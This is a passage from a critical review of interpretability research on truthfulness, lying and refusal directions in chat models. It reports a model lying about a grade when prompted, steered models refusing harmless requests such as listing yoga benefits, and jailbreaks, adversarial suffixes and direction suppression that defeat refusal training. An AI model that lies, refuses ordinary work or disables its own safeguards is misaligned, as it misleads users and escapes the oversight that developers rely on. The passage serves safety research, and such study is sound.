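The team concludes that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth, and that the low standard scores are largely due to dishonesty, meaning that a model knowingly gives answers that contradict that concept. The table supports the first claim better than the second. The standard score measures how probable an answer is as text, and a model can give a popular misconception a high probability without asserting it. Asking the 70-billion-parameter model for a rating also closed nearly three quarters of the gap between its standard score and its best LAT score, which means the researchers could get much of the supposedly concealed knowledge by asking for it.

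The team then tried to raise the standard score by control. Telling the model to be more truthful had not helped. The researchers therefore compared several ways of changing the activations:

| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of Activation Addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |

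The paper's headline result is a gain of 18.1 percentage points over zero-shot accuracy (the model's score without examples or control), using the contrast vector on the 13-billion-parameter model. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, a contrast vector is different for every input. The model processes each question and answer twice, once with an instruction to be truthful and once with an instruction to be untruthful. The researcher subtracts the untruthful run's activations from the truthful run's, then adds a quarter of the difference at every third layer over most of the network as the model processes the original text. This takes more than three times the usual computation. The fixed reading vector, which is closer to the steering vectors in the previous section, gained only 3.1 and 6.5 points. LoRRA trains small additional matrices to reproduce the effect of a contrast vector, so it adds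 almost no computation when the model runs.

Later criticism of the benchmark makes these gains harder to interpret. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), reports in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues responded by releasing a new version. Part of the problem was that a model shown all the options could pick the odd one out. That doesn't apply here, because Zou and colleagues scored each answer separately. But true and false answers also differ in wording, which still matters when answers are scored separately. *judging by the cover*, an audit of the benchmark, found that 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false ones. A vector that made the model favor "No" and cautious phrasing would therefore raise the score without making the model more honest. The reading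 vectors came from other data, so they are less likely to have picked up this quirk, but Zou and colleagues report no test that rules it out.

### Lying

The researchers ran true statements through the model under the honest and dishonest instructions described above. The resulting reading vector distinguished the two conditions in over 90% of new examples. This shows that the vector separated the two instructions, but not that it detected lying, because the statement was the same and true in both conditions and the model had not lied in either.

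Lies that the model wasn't asked to tell are a better test. The team built a lie detector by adding up the scores from the middle 20 layers at each token, and ran it on a 33-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, a chat model derived from Llama. In one scenario, the model played a student who had destroyed the teacher's gradebook and had to report a grade. It truthfully reported a D-minus. When the prompt added that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B-plus, and the detector's score rose. The detector also responded to the words "say that I did better" in a sentence that advised against lying. Zou and colleagues suggest that it detects thinking about lying as well as lying itself. It might equally respond to the topic of dishonesty, and a few scenarios aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

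In the paper's examples, the vector could be used to control the model's answers. Subtracting it caused a model to say that the highest mountain was in the United States, though the model had correctly named Everest before. Adding it made the model give the true answer even when the prompt told it to lie.

### Harmful requests

In the section most relevant to refusal, the team tested whether jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusal training, work by making harmful requests look harmless to the model. They built a reading vector for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna from 64 harmful instructions and 64 benign ones, and it classified over 90% of new instructions correctly. One jailbreak made the model comply with harmful requests about half the time, and another nearly always, yet the vector still distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy. In these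 cases, the model complied with requests that it still represented internally as harmful. Researchers later asked whether harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

The harmful instructions came from a test set and the benign ones from people's real conversations with chatbots. These sources also differ in style, so the vector may have captured style as well as harmfulness.

The team also used the vector for control. Adding it to every input would push harmless requests toward "harmful" too, so they tried a conditional version:

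$x' = x + \mathrm{sign}(x \cdot v)\, v$

This moves an activation further toward whichever side it is already on. The team tested both versions on 250 harmful and 250 harmless instructions. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests refused, then the share of harmless ones followed:

| | No jailbreak | Weaker jailbreak | Stronger jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 99% / 94% | 65% / 98% | 16% / 98% |
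| Vector always added | 99% / 86% | 78% / 95% | 81% / 92% |
| Conditional version | 99% / 88% | 84% / 96% | 83% / 92% |

The conditional version did better than constant addition, but it still made the model follow fewer harmless requests. Without a jailbreak, which is how most people use a model, the share it followed fell from 94% to 88%. The paper nevertheless describes the conditional version as preserving the model's usefulness on benign instructions.

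### From reading and control to a represented concept

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence about a direction. Correlation means that it predicts the concept. Manipulation means that strengthening or weakening it changes behavior, termination that removing it harms performance, and recovery that putting it back restores performance. They relied mostly on correlation and manipulation, and the argument from these runs roughly as follows:

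1. The direction predicts the concept in new texts, including texts unlike those used to find it.
2. Moving activations along the direction changes the model's behavior as a change in the concept should.
3. The best explanation of both facts is that the model represents the concept along this direction and uses it.

The weak point is the inference to the best explanation, because a vector can carry several correlated features. Suppose $t$ is a direction for truth, $s$ is a direction for cautious wording, and the researcher has found a mixture, $v = at + bs$. The score of a text is then

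$x \cdot v = a(x \cdot t) + b(x \cdot s)$

If true answers tend to be cautious, a vector $v$ that contains both a truth component and a caution component predicts truth with the help of both. Adding $v$ moves the model along both directions, and the cautious wording alone might improve the model's score. The vector might even predict truth because of one component and change the model's behavior because of the other.

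One experiment in the paper shows that a vector can affect behavior its label doesn't suggest. Adding a vector for happiness to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%, while a vector for sadness had no effect. The team compares this to people being more agreeable in a good mood. Alternatively, the happiness vector may also represent enthusiasm or readiness to agree, which would affect refusal more directly.

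Zou and colleagues derived truthfulness vectors from three sources, and the vectors transferred to the benchmark with similar performance. Any confounding feature would have to be present in all three sources and in the benchmark, so a quirk of one dataset is an unlikely explanation. However, the vectors could still be tracking caution, since caution could accompany truth in many datasets.

Comparisons with random vectors can show that some effects are specific. In one experiment, Llama 2 13B completed 89.3% of a set of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting a vector for memorized text cut this to 47.6%, or to 37.9% when the vector was found from the opening lines of books. Subtracting vectors with the same numbers in random order left it at 85.4% or higher. The model's accuracy on the dates of historical events barely changed, from 97.2% to 96.2%, so the drop in completed quotations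 was not just the result of general damage to the model. These comparisons can't show whether the memorization vector also captures something related, such as a formal or old-fashioned style.

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), an early survey, described the approach as promising but called for more ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component at a time. Ablation helps establish that the model needs a direction, but if the vector mixes two features, ablating it removes both. A more direct test would use texts in which the correlated features don't occur together, such as blunt true answers and cautious false ones. Researchers also have to fix the details of the steering test in advance because, as the review *REVEAL* (2026) notes, the measured effects depend on the protocol.

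A mixed vector may be good enough for monitoring as long as the correlation holds. Zou and colleagues found one case where it failed, when their immorality detector responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. They acknowledge that the detector may not reliably track intent.

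## The refusal direction: how it was found and what it does

Zou and colleagues had found a vector that identified harmful requests even when a jailbreak made the model comply, so a high score on that vector was not enough to make a model refuse. In 2023, Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began looking for what inside a chat model triggers the refusal itself. They first found a handful of components that could trigger a refusal. Later, with a larger team, they found a direction that refusal seemed to depend on.

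### Six attention heads that could start a refusal

Arditi published the first experiments in December 2023 under his username, in *Refusal mechanisms* (andyrdt, 2023). He and Obeso studied the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, each consisting of "Tell me how to make a" followed by an object such as a gun or a pie. Since only the object changed, differences in phrasing could not explain differences in the activations. They scored each run by how much more strongly the model favored "Sorry" than "Sure" as the first word of its reply.

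The main tool was activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a harmful request and a harmless one, saves the activations from both, then runs the harmless request again with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the harmful run. If the model now refuses, that activation was enough to cause a refusal.

Patching worked, as expected, in two places. In the early layers, replacing the activation at the object's name effectively changed the request from making a pie to making a gun. In the late layers, replacing the activation at the last token swapped in the reply the model was about to give to the gun prompt. Patching also worked, unexpectedly, in layers 5 to 15 at a token in the marker that closes the user's turn. This token's text is the same in every prompt, so any difference in its activations had to come from earlier tokens. When Arditi and Obeso patched it at layer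 9, the model refused, but the refusal was still about making a pie.

Attention heads move information from one token to another, and Llama 2-Chat has 1,024 of them across its layers. Arditi and Obeso patched them one at a time at the closing marker and kept the six whose effect on the score exceeded 0.005. Patching only those six produced a weak refusal, and doubling their contributions made it explicit. The model then declined to explain how to make a pie, saying that food can "promote unhealthy eating habits". When a user objected that pies are harmless, the model generally kept refusing, even though the researchers had stopped patching.

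The count of six heads depends on the setup. An independent blogger repeated the analysis with the same cutoff in *a replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'*, found 11 heads, and called the cutoff arbitrary. Arditi and Obeso tried other prompt templates and found four heads that appeared with every template, but tested only requests to make dangerous objects.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. While the model processed a harmful request, they replaced the six heads' outputs with those from a harmless request. In a separate test, they removed the heads' outputs altogether. The model still refused strongly in both tests.

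### Sufficient and necessary causes

A cause is sufficient if it brings about the effect, and necessary if the effect can't happen without it. Many office buildings have a fire-alarm handle on every floor, all wired to one bell. Pulling the third-floor handle is sufficient to ring the bell but not necessary, because someone could pull the fifth-floor handle instead. The wire that all the handles share is necessary, because cutting it stops every handle from ringing the bell.

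Arditi and Obeso's six attention heads could start a refusal, but the model could also refuse without them. If the researchers had tested only whether the heads could start a refusal, they might have concluded that they had found where refusal happens in the network. Adding a steering vector and observing the intended behavior has the same weakness, because it only tests sufficiency. To test necessity, a researcher has to remove the component or direction on a request the model would normally refuse, and check whether it still refuses.

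Both results could be true of the same network. Suppose twenty heads each add 1 to a running total when a request is harmful, and the model refuses if the total reaches 10.

| Request | What the researcher does | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Nothing | 20 | Refuses |
| Harmless | Nothing | 0 | Answers |
| Harmless | Switches on six heads | 6 | Answers |
| Harmless | Switches on six heads at double strength | 12 | Refuses |
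| Harmful | Removes the same six heads | 14 | Refuses |

Refusal in this network depends on the heads' combined output, but no small group of heads is necessary. The residual stream would be a natural place for that combined output, because every component adds its output there. Arditi and Obeso already had some evidence for this. The six heads' outputs differed between harmful and harmless requests in similar directions. When the researchers averaged these into one direction, they could use it to both increase and decrease refusal, which they had not managed with the heads themselves.

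### From components to a direction

Arditi and Obeso continued the work with colleagues, partly through research training programs. Their April 2024 preview of the results, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, describes how the approach changed. The team first traced a rough outline of a refusal circuit but learned little about refusal from it. They then switched from identifying the components involved to looking for a feature, a property that the model represents in the residual stream. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later called this a fallback idea. He had assumed that most concepts were single directions and did not expect the paper to attract much attention.

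The preview also suggests why the circuit was hard to find. Some earlier research indicated that fine-tuning builds few new circuits and mostly nudges activations toward existing regions. If so, a behavior that comes only from fine-tuning may have no circuit of its own.

The team hypothesized that many kinds of harmful request produce the same intermediate feature, and that the model refuses once this feature is present. If so, adding the feature to a harmless request should cause a refusal, and removing it from a harmful request should prevent one.

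Arditi and colleagues published the full paper in June 2024 and revised it that October, and it appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested 13 chat models from five families:

| Family | Billions of parameters | Main method of safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | Fine-tuning |
| Yi | 6, 34 | Fine-tuning |
| Gemma | 2, 7 | Preference optimization |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | Preference optimization |
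| Llama 3 | 8, 70 | Preference optimization |

Preference optimization trains a model on judgments about which of several replies is better, and includes the RLHF that Meta used for Llama 2. Since the set covers both methods, the result can't be specific to one of them.

For each model, the team used 128 harmful instructions from published safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction, because by then the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply. The unexpected signal in the December experiments had appeared in the same part of the prompt.

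They then took the difference between the two groups' mean activations at every layer and every token after the instruction. This gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token, so a model with 18 layers and five such tokens would have 90. They compared the candidates on 32 further instructions of each kind and kept one per model, which they called the refusal direction.

Picking the best of many candidates can make a result look stronger than it is, so the team tested the chosen direction on instructions they had not used to compute or select it. The preview provides a further check, since directions the team had selected only for their effect on harmful requests also caused refusals when added to harmless ones.

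The choice of instructions is a weaker point of the larger study. In December, each harmful request differed from its harmless counterpart in a single object. This time, the two groups came from different collections, so the direction may partly capture style, as with the harmfulness vector of Zou and colleagues. The preview reports that the first principal component alone separated the two groups, and that from some layer onward it matched the difference in means. The team took this as strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional. But the plot shows only that the two collections differ mostly along one line, perhaps partly because of style, and only the causal tests can show whether that line is related to refusal.

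### Adding the direction to harmless requests

To test whether the direction is sufficient to cause refusal, the team added the vector to the model's activations at every token of 100 harmless instructions, at the layer where they had found it. The vector is as long as the average gap between harmful and harmless requests, so adding it once moves a typical harmless request to about where a typical harmful one lies, and the team did not have to search for a strength.

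The models then refused harmless requests, often with an explanation. When asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B normally listed flexibility, strength and less back pain. With the vector added, it declined to discuss the benefits of yoga because "it can be dangerous and potentially harmful", and warned that poses can strain the body. In examples from the preview, Gemma refused to list five books on machine learning, calling this unethical, and refused to describe the value of games in education.

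With the vector added, Gemma's refusal still included an objection specific to yoga. Llama 2-Chat's refusal likewise included an objection specific to pies when Arditi and Obeso patched the six heads. Both models seem to represent the subject of a request separately from whatever triggers the refusal.

The team did not consider this half of the result surprising. Zou and colleagues had already made Vicuna 13B refuse somewhat more harmless requests by adding their harmfulness vector. The team's vector produced a much larger increase, probably in part because they added it at every token, including each new token of the reply. It also worked in free text, where a vector that Panickssery and colleagues built from multiple-choice questions had failed.

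### Suppressing it on harmful requests

When Arditi and colleagues suppressed the direction, the models largely stopped refusing a separate set of 100 harmful requests and often gave unsafe answers. This was the more novel finding, and it is the evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal.

The team scored each reply for refusal and safety. For the refusal score, they checked whether the reply contained any of a list of stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This check is quick and easy to repeat, but it makes predictable mistakes. It counts a reply that apologizes and then complies as refusing, and gibberish as not refusing. For the safety score, they used Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe.

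Each score partly makes up for the other's limitations. If suppressing the direction had only made the models incoherent, the stock refusal phrases would have disappeared, but Llama Guard 2 would have flagged little text as harmful. Both scores fell, so the models were producing recognizably harmful answers. A classifier can still mislabel a vague or useless answer as harmful, and neither score measures accuracy.

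The paper describes the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" is a little strong, because removing the direction stopped most refusals but not all. It also applies only to the vector as a whole, which may mix several features.

### Effects on other abilities

A direction that carried general knowledge or reasoning as well as refusal would be hard to interpret, because suppressing it would damage much else. To check, the team ran the models on standard tests with and without the suppression. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, ARC of school science questions, and GSM8K of math word problems. The table gives the change in percentage points for the largest model in each family:

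| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The changes on the first three tests are small and go in both directions, as would be expected from random variation. The team ran two more tests of general ability on the full set of models. Every model except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B scored within the 99% confidence interval of its original result on all five tests.

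Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark includes questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects models are trained to refuse. They also cite an earlier study in which fine-tuning away a model's safety training lowered its TruthfulQA score.

The wording of the benchmark is another possible explanation. The audit in the previous section found that true answers on TruthfulQA open with a negation far more often than false ones. A model that is now less likely to answer with a negation might therefore lose points even if it has lost no knowledge. This would still be a side effect, since correcting a false assumption is different from refusing a request. The team did not test this explanation.

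These scores are weaker evidence of how the models perform in conversation. To match a public leaderboard, the team ran the tests without the chat format, which the models were using when they refused. Arditi and colleagues used several measures of coherence because they consider each one flawed in some way.

### Llama 2 and its system prompt

The largest exception to the main result involves the default system prompts that developers supply with their chat models. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit instructions to avoid harmful content. Qwen's is much shorter and has no such guidance.

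In a further comparison, the team suppressed the direction and gave six models 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. HarmBench's own classifier judged whether each model had complied. The table gives the share of requests with which it did:

| Model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
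| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With its system prompt in place, Llama 2 70B complied with fewer than one request in twenty, even when the refusal direction was suppressed. In this setting the direction was not necessary, at least for avoiding a harmful answer, so the model must have had some other way to decline.

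In an earlier version of their paper, Arditi and colleagues guessed that suppressing the direction disables the refusals a model learned in training but not its ability to follow instructions, so Llama 2 still obeys a system prompt that tells it to be safe. Qwen's prompt would then have less effect because its wording does not mention harm. The team later tested this explanation on Qwen, and the results did not support it. The difference may instead come from how the two developers trained their models to treat system prompts. Meta, for example, had used safety instructions in training Llama 2-Chat.

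The exception matters for the general claim because three of the 13 models are Llama 2 models, and because people often use chat models with a system prompt. Results obtained without a system prompt describe the model's trained refusals but may not describe how it behaves when explicitly told to be careful.

### How one jailbreak affects the direction

The evidence so far came from the researchers' own interventions. They also tested whether the direction changes when someone gets past a refusal using text alone. For this they used an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. A computer search optimizes the string, which is usually meaningless to a person.

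The researchers tested one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in the set, using 128 harmful instructions that it normally refused. The model processed each instruction three times: alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix was a control, since adding any nonsense to a prompt might change the activations. They also ran 128 harmless instructions for comparison.

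The team measured the cosine similarity between the activations at the last token and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The harmful instructions produced high similarity, and adding the random suffix changed it little. Adding the adversarial suffix reduced it sharply, to about the level of the harmless instructions.

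The team then looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction. These heads normally attend to the instruction, which contains the harmful content. When the adversarial suffix was added, they attended mostly to it, and their contribution to the direction fell. The suffix therefore seems to work by diverting attention from the harmful words, which would explain how meaningless text can have such a specific effect.

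This contrasts with the result from Zou and colleagues, whose harmfulness vector scored about as high with a jailbreak as without one. The two teams used different models and built their vectors differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Both results could also hold if a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately and the suffix mainly weakens the representation of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes later evidence for this separation, including cases where a jailbreak suppresses refusal but the model still represents the request as harmful.

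The experiment used one suffix on one small model. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to fully explain how suffixes work. Jailbreaks that rely on a story or role-play may work differently.

### What the direction represents, and the limits the team set

The "refusal direction" is named for its effect. In the preview, the team makes no claim about what the direction represents, and says it could be "harm", "danger" or something with no human interpretation. Gemma's objection that yoga can be dangerous fits a direction for harm and a direction for refusal equally well. The refusals in a chat model's training data usually give harm as the reason, so a model pushed into refusing might give the same reason.

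In early checks by Arditi and colleagues, base models already seemed to represent harmfulness, and safety training seemed to connect refusal to that representation. This is some evidence that the direction at least partly represents harm. It also agrees with the finding by Panickssery and colleagues that vectors from the Llama 2 base model could steer its chat version.

Arditi and colleagues present their work as an existence proof that each model they tested has such a direction, and leave the best way of finding it to others. Their method relies on several heuristics, including the choice of token positions and the rule for selecting one candidate. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) still describe identifying behaviors such as refusal in a model's activations as a significant challenge. A better method might find a direction less mixed with other differences between the two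 sets of instructions.

The team also could not explain how a model computes the direction from the words of a request, or how later layers turn it into the text of a refusal. The eight heads in Qwen 1.8B partly explain the first step, but only for that model.

The team warns that the result may not hold for models they did not test, especially larger models, proprietary models and models trained by other methods. Finding one effective direction also does not rule out others, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The team judged that publishing their work did not substantially change the risks of open weights, because fine-tuning could already undo safety training.

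## What "a single direction" does and does not mean

Arditi and colleagues found that changing one direction in a chat model's activations changes whether the model refuses. It is easy to run four different claims together here:

- One direction is enough to change refusal.
- It is the only direction that can do so.
- It is the model's representation of harm.
- It is everything that safety training added.

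The original tests support only the claim that one direction is enough, with an exception for Llama 2 with its default system prompt. The team kept one candidate direction per model, so the tests do not show whether others would also have worked. The team made no claim about what the direction represents. The main experiments used finished chat models, so they could not separate what safety training added from what was already there.

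The paper describes the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, but more than one direction can fit that description. If one pattern in a network triggers another, and that one triggers the refusal, each can be both necessary and sufficient. Similarly, in a row of dominoes, tipping either the third or the fourth is enough to bring down the last, and removing either one keeps the last standing when someone tips the first.

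### A direction also needs a zero point

Earlier methods assumed that an activation contains none of a behavior at the zero vector, where every number is 0. Marshall and colleagues argue that nothing justifies this assumption, just as 0°F does not mean that there is no heat. Typical activations are often far from the zero vector, and a model's usual level of most behaviors isn't zero.

Suppose that casual messages average 8 along a direction for formality and formal ones average 12. Removing the direction altogether puts every message at 0, which is twice as far below the casual average as the formal average is above it. The later layers may never have had to deal with an activation like that. Marshall and colleagues instead measure from a reference point $x_0$, the average activation of examples without the behavior. If $r$ is the difference in means, an activation $x$ has the score

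$\alpha = \frac{r \cdot (x - x_0)}{\|r\|^2}$

The casual average now scores 0 and the formal average scores 1. This function is affine because it has a constant term, without which it would be linear.

The team applied the idea to refusal in ten open-weight models and had Llama 3 70B judge the replies. In Llama 3 8B, fixing the score controlled refusal much more consistently than adding the same amount to every activation. Harmful and harmless prompts led to refusal at nearly the same rate, but only when the score was set slightly below 0 or above 1. Control was still imperfect, and a more sophisticated way to erase the concept did not improve it in preliminary tests.

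The zero point mattered most in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries a running state forward through the text instead of using attention. Removing the refusal direction outright made this model produce gibberish, while using the reference point kept its text coherent. Gibberish doesn't count as refusal, so a careless test on this model would have seemed to show that the direction was necessary for refusing. This problem is unlikely to explain the original result, because most of those 13 models kept their scores on standard tests. The correction also still uses only one direction.

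### Several directions can do the same job

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other refusal directions. They started from a random vector, rather than from averaged activations, and used gradients to adjust it until adding it made the model refuse and removing it stopped refusals without changing replies to harmless requests. They tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

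Their vectors had fewer side effects than the difference in means. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA without intervention, 52.8 with the difference in means suppressed, and 56.7 with the optimized vector suppressed. Across seven models, the loss was about 40% smaller on average with the optimized vectors. So at least part of the drop in truthfulness that Arditi and colleagues reported seems to come from other things mixed into their vector rather than from refusal itself.

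The team then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. It contains every vector of the form

$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \quad \lambda_i \ge 0$

except zero, where the edges $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are at right angles to each other. With two edges the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is the space inside the corner of a room. The multipliers can't be negative, because a negative one could push the model toward complying.

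The team found cones of up to five dimensions in the models it tested, and checked each cone by drawing 256 vectors from it. The weakest of these vectors became less effective as the cones gained dimensions, especially in small models, and in Gemma 2 2B performance fell beyond four dimensions. Larger models may have room for more dimensions because they use more numbers to represent each token. Qwen 2.5 14B uses 5,120, while the 1.5B version uses 1,536.

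Overlap between the vectors in a five-dimensional cone and one underlying direction could explain the result only if removing a fifth of an activation's extent along that direction were enough to stop a refusal. A line through the middle of the cone has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with each edge, so removing one edge from an activation that lies along the line reduces its extent along the line by only a fifth.

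Two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent. The team found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, but suppressing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if suppressing one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

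Several directions nearly met this condition and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, though each new direction had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and suppressing four or more stopped more than suppressing the difference in means did. Suppressing several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain, which suggests that the independent directions were not just copies of one signal.

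This is good evidence that there is more than one direction, but weaker evidence about how many mechanisms the model normally uses. The team trained all its vectors on the same example replies, which it produced by steering with the original difference in means. The team acknowledges that these shared targets may limit how distinct the directions can be. Optimization can also find ways to control a network that the network rarely uses on its own. To address this, the team optimized adversarial suffixes to weaken one of the independent directions. The suffixes got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as suppressing the direction did. Text alone can therefore weaken the direction, though this doesn't show that the model depends on it when handling ordinary requests.

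### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

If the refusal direction were the model's representation of harm, moving an activation along it should change whether the model judges a request harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on Llama 2-Chat 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template that follows it, just before the reply begins.

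Harm and refusal usually go together, so the team concentrated on harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the request, the activations for these cases grouped mainly by harm, so a harmful request that the model would answer still resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they grouped mainly by refusal, so the same request resembled the harmless ones that the model answered. Zou and colleagues had not separated harm from refusal in this way when they built their harmfulness vector.

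The team computed a difference in means at each of the two tokens, giving a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Both could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

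To tell the two apart by their effects, the team added a question after each request. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also a word that goes with refusing. The results for Qwen2 were:

| Request | Change to the activations | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
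| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | Increasingly "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | No |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | No |
| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | Certainly |

Only the harmfulness direction changed the answers the way a change in judgment would. The team found similar results in the other models, so the two directions do different things.

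It is less clear that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment unchanged. If the direction only favors words like "No", it could hide a change in judgment, because a harmless request that now seemed harmful would still get a "No". Subtracting the direction would then push the model away from such words, which would explain why doing so on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", an answer that makes no sense as a judgment of harm.

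### Does a jailbreak hide the harm?

If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, that might explain why the harmfulness vector from Zou and colleagues kept working under jailbreaks, while an adversarial suffix lowered the refusal signal from Arditi and colleagues to about the level seen with harmless prompts.

Zhao and colleagues measured both signals in the same models. Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates, which wrap a request in a prepared text, generally suppressed the refusal signal. The table shows how often the harmfulness signal still marked a request as harmful after the jailbreak had worked:

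| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Jailbreak template | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Separate signals convincingly explain suffix jailbreaks, the kind that Arditi and colleagues studied. Persuasion seems to work differently, since it often also led the model to represent the request as harmless. Rewording a request can change its content, whereas adding a suffix leaves the original words in place.

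The explanation is incomplete. Zou and colleagues read the last token by default, and Zhao and colleagues find mostly refusal there. If Zou and colleagues also used the last token for harmfulness, their harmfulness vector should have weakened along with the refusals.

The two earlier teams also measured different things. One tested whether a signal still separated two groups, and the other measured how strong the signal was. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the signal's average from 10 to 3 on harmful requests and from 3 to −2 on harmless ones. The average for harmful requests is now what it normally is for harmless ones, but the two groups are still 5 apart. A single signal could therefore have produced both results, although it would not explain why Zhao and colleagues found different patterns at different tokens.

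### Refusing for other reasons

Chat models also decline because they don't know the answer, a question is unclear, or the prompt tells them to. If one direction controlled all refusals, it should appear in these cases too.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals from ignorance with refusals for safety. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests. Each set has one request about something invented or unknowable, one about something real but sensitive, and two near copies that the model should answer. They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

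They subtracted each answerable copy from its counterpart to get a direction for each kind of refusal. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. The paper also reports that each direction, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them. This adds no evidence because it follows from the cosine similarity, and even two directions at right angles would each have a component of 0.71 along that line.

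The two kinds of refusal overlapped only partly. A classifier trained to recognize safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals from ignorance, but one trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. In the final layer, the shared part of the two directions favored general words of refusal such as "sorry", while the difference between them separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that earlier layers commit the model to refusing and later layers specify the reason.

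Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found much less overlap. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B and computed directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests, using 64 pairs for each. The cosine similarity between the most effective directions was 0.19 for missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 for ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm.

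Differences in method probably explain part of the gap between 0.19 and the values of 0.70 or higher. Son and colleagues picked the layer with the best agreement, while Itai and colleagues compared directions from the layers where each direction had the most effect. Son and colleagues also used the same topics for both kinds of refusal. A model may respond to a question about an invented person's phone number much as it does to one about a private individual's, in which case both refusals would partly concern privacy. The two studies also used different models, but Son and colleagues found strong agreement again in two more recent ones.

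Changing one kind of refusal could affect another even when their directions had low similarity. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction, Qwen3-4B named an actress for a fictional film character it had previously said it could not recall. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model more willing to answer questions beyond its knowledge but barely affected its refusals of harmful requests.

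The same team tested a weakness in the original method, which took harmful and harmless requests from unrelated collections. Directions from pairs of requests that differed only in the words that should prompt a refusal had consistently larger effects than those from unrelated collections. This supports the suspicion that the original refusal direction partly reflects differences in style.

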